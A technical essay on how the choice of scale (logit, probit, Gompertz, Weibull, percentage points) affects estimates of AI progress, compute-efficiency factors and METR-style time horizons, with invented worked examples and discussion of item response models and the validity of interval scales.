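A compute factor is the ratio of the compute that old and new methods need to reach the same score. On a chart of score against log compute, it appears as the horizontal distance between two curves. When both groups contain models with the same score, an analyst can read this distance from the chart without assuming a link function, because replacing accuracy with its logit moves points only vertically.

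The change from Flan UL2 to Minitron 4B is a comparison of this kind. Compute fell 50-fold, from 10^23.1 to 10^21.4 operations, at nearly the same score. Such comparisons are weak because they depend on a few unusually efficient models. When Mertens and colleagues included small developers, the reduction became 8,000-fold.

A regression uses all the models, but it measures the vertical distance between the curves in logits and divides by the slope to get the horizontal distance. The choice of link therefore affects both the gain and the slope. The errors from a wrong link cancel if it stretches both by the same factor, but not if the slope is averaged over a wide range of scores and the gain comes from one part of that range. A gain of one logit corresponds to a factor of 8 with the slope for small models, 19 with the slope for the full sample, and 139 with the slope for large models.

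The conversion also magnifies errors, because the slope is in an exponent. If the slope is 10% too low, a true factor of 7.5 is estimated as 9.4, and a true factor of 1,000 as about 2,150. Claims about very large savings in compute are therefore the most sensitive to the choice of link.

The formula assumes that better methods multiply effective compute by the same factor, M, for every model, but a single factor may not exist. On MATH Level 5, Zhang and colleagues found that the best attainable scores improved mainly at high compute, with little sign of improvement at low compute. Some of that contrast could come from the flat bottom of the S-shaped curve, where even a large factor adds few points. But in a separate regression on the logit of the best attainable score, the coefficient on the logarithm of model size rose over time, from 0.25 to 0.76 on MATH Level 5 and from 0 to 0.47 on MMLU-Pro.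 If larger models benefit more from new methods, M depends on model size.

The experiments with hints directly test a similar exchange rate. The formula of van Adrichem and colleagues implies that a given amount of help is worth the same increase in log compute at every score above the floor. When the stronger model guided word choice, a single formula for all models and levels of help fitted as well as separate curves, with an average error of 1.7 points for both. With partial solutions, the single formula had errors of 3.1 to 3.3 points, compared with 1.6 to 1.8 for separate curves. A constant exchange rate therefore described the effect of guided word choice well and that of partial solutions more roughly. For training methods, an analyst can check whether the rate is constant by calculating the compute factor separately at low, middle and high scores, wherever old and new models overlap.

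## Testing the result and choosing another scale

A conclusion about rates shouldn't depend on where the scores lie on the scale. After correcting the scores for guessing and faulty items, an analyst can test this by comparing the logits with an outside measure of ability, comparing easy items with hard ones, and replacing the logit with other curves. The table shows two invented cases for trying these checks. Each case follows its own series of record-setting models. Each benchmark has 3,000 items, enough to keep sampling error small, and none of the items are faulty or can be guessed.

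| Year | Score on C | Time horizon | Score on D | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 30 min | 50% | 30 min |
| 1 | 30% | 60 min | 70% | 120 min |
| 2 | 60% | 300 min | 88% | 480 min |

Progress appears to accelerate on both C and D. On C, the logit rises 2.32 times as fast in the second year as in the first, and on D it rises 1.35 times as fast.

### Curvature against an outside measure

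The first check is to plot the logits against a measure from other tasks, such as the models' time horizons. If equal gains in log-odds and equal gains on the other measure both represent equal gains in ability, the points fall on a straight line. With many models, the analyst can test for curvature by adding a squared term to the regression and checking whether its coefficient clearly differs from zero.

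On C, the logit rises by 0.54 per doubling of the time horizon in both years, so the acceleration appears on both measures. On D, it rises by 0.42 per doubling in the first year and 0.57 in the second, although the time horizon doubled twice in each year. When the plot bends like this, the analyst can report progress in the outside unit or use only the scores in the range where the plot is straight.

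The outside measure may also be the one that bends. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested whether the logarithm of human completion time measures difficulty for AI in equal steps. They reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks with the equation

logit(P) = α − β·f(log t)

Here t is the time people take to complete a task, α differs between AI systems, and f is a flexible rising curve that all the systems share. METR's method assumes f is a straight line. In a fuller version, each task can also be harder or easier than expected for its length.

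The fitted curve is close to straight over most of the range, but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising a time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The curved versions predicted held-out results better than the straight line. If a benchmark's logits hardly rise while time horizons go from 3 to 30 minutes, that small rise may be an accurate measure of progress.

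### Easy and hard items

The second check requires results for individual items. The analyst splits the benchmark into an easy half and a hard half, converts each half's scores to logits, and divides the second year's gain by the first year's. This ratio should be the same for both halves, although the gains themselves can differ because the halves may have different discriminations.

The split should be based on human completion times or the results of other models rather than the results of the models being compared. Otherwise, items that a model failed through bad luck end up in the hard half and distort its trend. Both halves also need scores well away from 0 and 100%.

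Suppose accuracy on the easy half of C rises from 27.7% to 40.2% and then to 71.7%, and accuracy on the hard half rises from 12.3% to 19.8% and then to 48.3%. In log-odds, the second gain is 2.4 times the first in both halves, so C passes the test.

D's scores come from items with difficulties spread evenly from −6 to 6 and models whose ability rises by 2.4 logits a year. On the hard half, scores rise from 11.5% to 41.0% and then to 75.7%. These are gains of 1.68 and 1.50 logits, so progress slows slightly there, although it accelerates on the benchmark as a whole. The easy half ends at 99.9%, with about two wrong answers out of 1,500, which is too few to measure the pace well.

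A benchmark that fails this check needs either a narrower selection of items or a model of each item. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because the two halves, like two benchmarks, can share the same bend.

### Refitting with other curves

The third check needs only the scores. The analyst repeats the comparison with probits, with percentage points and with curves that are not symmetric around 50%. Two common asymmetric transforms are

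Gompertz: −ln(−ln(p))

Weibull: ln(−ln(1−p))

The Gompertz transform behaves like the logit near 100% but stretches low scores less. The Weibull transform behaves like the logit near zero but stretches high scores less. Together they test a wider range of shapes than the mildly asymmetric logits that Mertens and colleagues tried. The table gives the second year's gain divided by the first year's:

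| Scale | Benchmark C | Benchmark D |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | 2.32 | 1.35 |
| Probit | 2.45 | 1.24 |
| Gompertz | 2.95 | 1.54 |
| Weibull | 2.01 | 1.02 |
| Percentage points | 3.00 | 0.90 |

Progress on C still accelerates when the scale changes, with the second year between two and three times as fast as the first. The logit stretches scores near 20% more than scores near 50%, which raises the first year's gain relative to the second's, but the second year's gain is still much larger. On D, whether the pace appears to change depends on how much the chosen curve stretches scores near the ceiling. An analyst should report a range for C and draw no conclusion about a change of pace on D.

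Forecasts are even more sensitive to the choice of scale. If D's second-year rate continued, its score would reach 99% after 2.3 years on the logit scale, 1.8 on the probit scale, 2.5 on the Gompertz scale and 1.4 on the Weibull scale. On the percentage-point scale, it would take about seven months.

### Fit and mechanism in EdgeBench

It would be convenient to keep whichever curve fits best. *EdgeBench* (2026), a benchmark from ByteDance's Seed research team, shows why this rarely works even with very clean data. It measures how AI agents improve while they work on a task for at least 12 hours. The team ran five models three times on each of 134 tasks, and averaged the best score each had reached after t hours. They fitted

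S(t) = S_max/(1+(t_mid/t)^β)

where S_max is the ceiling and t_mid the time at which the score reaches half of it. The logit of S/S_max is then a straight line in log time. The R² was at least 0.997 for every model.

Other curves did almost as well. The table shows typical errors in points on a 100-point scale, pooled over runs of 12, 28 and 72 hours:

| Curve | Error |
|---|---|
| Logistic in log time | 0.390 |
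| Normal in log time | 0.398 |
| Gompertz in log time | 0.402 |
| Weibull | 0.404 |
| Straight line in log time | 0.717 |

The data are evidence against a straight line, even though it has one fewer parameter. But the best and worst S-shaped curves differ by only 0.014 points. Each curve's ceiling is fitted separately, which can offset much of the difference in shape.

*EdgeBench* accepts that fit can't decide between the candidate curves and chooses the logistic because of the process it implies. If y is the share of the attainable score already reached, the logistic curve rises at a rate of βy(1−y) in log time. The team interprets y as finished work that helps with the rest, such as a working program that makes later bugs easier to find, and 1−y as the work that remains. The Weibull curve describes independent attempts, where nothing carries over from one to the next. To test whether earlier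 work helps, the team gave Claude Opus 4.8 one continuous 12-hour run on each of 17 tasks and compared it with the best of six separate 2-hour attempts. The continuous runs averaged 43.0, and the best separate attempts averaged 36.1.

That is good evidence that accumulated work helps, but several curves are compatible with it. The Gompertz curve grows at a speed proportional to y·ln(1/y), which also depends on finished work. The team rejects it because it implies very rapid relative growth at the start, whereas they expect agents to need time to get started. This expectation is reasonable, but the experiment didn't test it. A logistic distribution of item difficulties can also produce the logistic curve without any accumulation.

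The argument must also hold for the average across tasks. The average of many logistic curves is logistic only if the tasks reach their midpoints at about the same time and progress at similar speeds. If the midpoints differ, the variance of y across tasks slows the average even when the speeds are equal, just as V does in the formula for the benchmark's slope. The team explicitly assumes similar midpoints and speeds, but progress on their tasks ranges from smooth improvement to long plateaus with sudden breakthroughs, so this assumption should be tested separately.

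*EdgeBench* proposes a test that could reject its choice of curve. Plotted against log time, a logistic curve rises fastest at 50% of its ceiling, a Gompertz curve at 37% and a Weibull curve at 63%. The test requires a well-measured ceiling, because fastest growth at a score of 30 would fit either a logistic curve with a ceiling of 60 or a Gompertz curve with a ceiling of 81. It also can't distinguish the logit from the probit. Even a correct account of how an agent improves over hours wouldn't explain why scores should follow the same curve across model releases.

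### METR's test of its own assumptions

METR has run the third check on time horizons, where the curve relates success to task length. Its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) compares the standard logistic fit with eleven alternatives, including a Weibull curve, a curve with much thicker tails, a slope shared by all AI models, and several methods that assume no particular curve shape.

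The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail them. A few such failures make the fitted slope shallower, which raises the 50% time horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. To demonstrate this, METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones.

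For recent models, reasonable alternatives lower the 50% time horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% one by up to 100%. Estimates for earlier models generally change less. At the recent pace of about 2.7 doublings a year, a 35% reduction equals less than three months of progress, but it matters more when comparing neighbouring models. If Opus 4.6's time horizon fell by 35% and Opus 4.5's stayed the same, the gain between them would shrink from 1.3 doublings to about 0.7.

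METR also compared how well the methods predict unseen results, by leaving out one family of similar tasks at a time. The logistic curve with a shared slope did best, and several others came close, including the standard fit and the Weibull curve. Nguyen and Fithian confirmed that sharing the slope improves accuracy on 11 of their 12 measures. A shared slope also makes comparisons simpler, because the ratio between two models' time horizons is the same at 50% and 80% success. With separate slopes, one model can have a longer time horizon than another at 50% but a shorter one at 80%.

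Other choices can affect the time horizon as much as the choice of curve. Leaving out the public tasks reduces Opus 4.6's time horizon by 40%, mostly because of a few machine-learning tasks on which it did very well. Human completion times are noisy, and METR estimates that only 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. Under the standard fit, correcting for this noise might lower Opus 4.6's time horizon by 25 to 40%, but this estimate is very uncertain. The choice of tasks is the largest source of error, often a factor of two in either direction.

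Estimated growth rates are less sensitive to measurement error than estimated levels. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for uncertainty in how long tasks take humans when estimating the trend, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Counting failed human attempts raised the time horizons by 28 to 47%. An error that multiplies every model's time horizon by the same factor doesn't affect the doubling time, but an error that grows with task length does. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for an error of the second kind that would arise if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people.

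According to *Joining Epoch AI and linkpost*, the same statistician worked on METR's study and Epoch AI's April 2026 analysis of acceleration, so the two are not fully independent checks on each other.

### Modelling each item

If a benchmark fails the second check, the main remedy is to fit a curve to each item instead of transforming the benchmark's average score. The usual choice is the two-parameter model, the logistic item curve with a separate discrimination a_j and difficulty b_j for each item j.

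One way to fit it is to alternate between estimating the models' abilities and the items' parameters. The analyst first makes a rough estimate of each model's ability from its total score. For each item, a logistic regression of right and wrong answers on ability then gives the slope a_j and the midpoint b_j. With these values fixed, the analyst re-estimates each model's ability as the value that makes its answers most likely, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. On D, with enough data, this would recover the steady rise of 2.4 a year that is not visible in the logit of the average score.

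The method needs each model's result on each item, and it needs many models. For an item with a discrimination of 1, the standard error of the estimated difficulty is at least 2/√n with n models, or 0.45 logits with 20 models and 0.2 with 100. This minimum assumes that the models' abilities are already known and are all close to the item's difficulty. The models also have to cover a range of abilities, because an item that all of them solve has no finite difficulty estimate. If every model above some ability solves an item and every model below it fails, the best-fitting discrimination is infinite.

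Epoch AI used this method for its combined mathematics index. It combined per-question results from MATH Level 5, FrontierMath, and a set of mock AIME problems with results from MathArena, a site that tests models on mathematics competitions. The fit includes penalties on slopes and difficulties to prevent extreme estimates. Epoch AI chose the strength of these penalties so that 95% of the slopes would lie within a factor of 10 of the median. It fixed the scale by setting a = 1 and b = 0 for one question of medium difficulty, which was answered by as many models as any other. It then rescaled the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have the same values as on the general index.

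A range as wide as a factor of 10 in either direction suggests that questions differ greatly in discrimination, or that the data measure many of the slopes poorly. The chosen penalty strength also affects the result, and repeating the fit with weaker and stronger penalties would show how much. For the WeirdML index, Epoch AI first corrected each question's score for its own guessing rate and ceiling. The corrected scores are no longer simply right or wrong, so Epoch AI fitted the curves by least squares.

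An item-level model allows the benchmark's average to have any shape that the items produce. It still assumes that one ability drives every answer and that each item's curve is logistic.

### Whether the intervals are real

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that the distances between scores depend entirely on the assumption that accuracy follows a logistic curve. On a logistic scale, going from 27% to 50% is one unit of ability and going from 27% to 88% is three, because of the curve's shape. Other curves can also fit benchmark data, and they would give different distances.

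The problem remains even if the logistic model predicts every answer perfectly. Under Rasch's model, an AI model of ability θ solves an item of difficulty b with probability e^θ/(e^θ+e^b). Suppose three successive AI models have abilities of 0, 1 and 2. If we define ability as η = e^θ instead, the probability becomes η/(η+e^b). Its value is unchanged for each model and item, so no benchmark result could favour one scale over the other. But the three abilities are now 1, 2.7 and 7.4, so steady progress has become an acceleration.

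The psychologist Joel Michell makes a similar objection to psychometrics, the science of mental testing. He argues that its statistical models assume traits such as intelligence are quantities, when the field should establish that they are. Lewis applies this objection to AI and describes what scores can still show without the assumption. Mokken scaling, a psychometric method, requires only that the chance of success never falls as ability rises. The resulting scores rank models but don't measure the distances between them.

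This loss would leave most broad impressions of progress unchanged. Lewis finds a correlation of about 0.97 between models' values on Epoch AI's general index and their ranks. But ranks are a poor unit for measuring rates of progress, because a developer that split one large improvement into a hundred small releases would appear to have made a hundred times as much progress.

In Rasch's model, all items have the same discrimination, so a gain of one unit in ability multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every item, easy or hard. The size of a step therefore has a definite meaning that doesn't depend on which items the analyst picks. Elo ratings in chess have the same property, since gaining 100 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by about 1.8 against every opponent. An analyst can test for this property by checking whether easy and hard items give the same difference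 in ability between two AI models. A benchmark with unequal discriminations fails that test, so the data constrain the intervals once the analyst requires this property.

Few benchmarks meet the condition. Developers could meet it by selecting items with similar discrimination, but that might leave out skills that matter. The reply also shows only that the log-odds of answering questions correctly form an interval scale. Lewis objects that the ability people care about, such as skill at mathematics, could be any increasing function of those log-odds. The transformation from θ to η is one such function.

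Oddly, the distances also come from randomness in the models' answers. If models always solved the items below their level and never those above it, the results would show which items lie between two models but not how far apart the models are. If less random answers made every item's curve twice as steep, all distances in logits would double, but the order of the models and items would stay the same.

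Lewis considers economic measures the least bad alternative because the price people will pay for a better model is already in a unit they care about. But prices also depend on competition and on how quickly businesses adopt the technology, so they only roughly indicate what models can do.

Some comparisons don't require measuring the distance between scores. If one developer's models reach 60% on a benchmark seven months after another's, that lag doesn't depend on the scale, and neither does a compute factor read from a chart. An analyst can also say whether the lag at 60% is longer than the lag at 80% without choosing a scale. A claim that progress on a single benchmark has accelerated does require choosing one, because it compares the sizes of gains that start from different scores.
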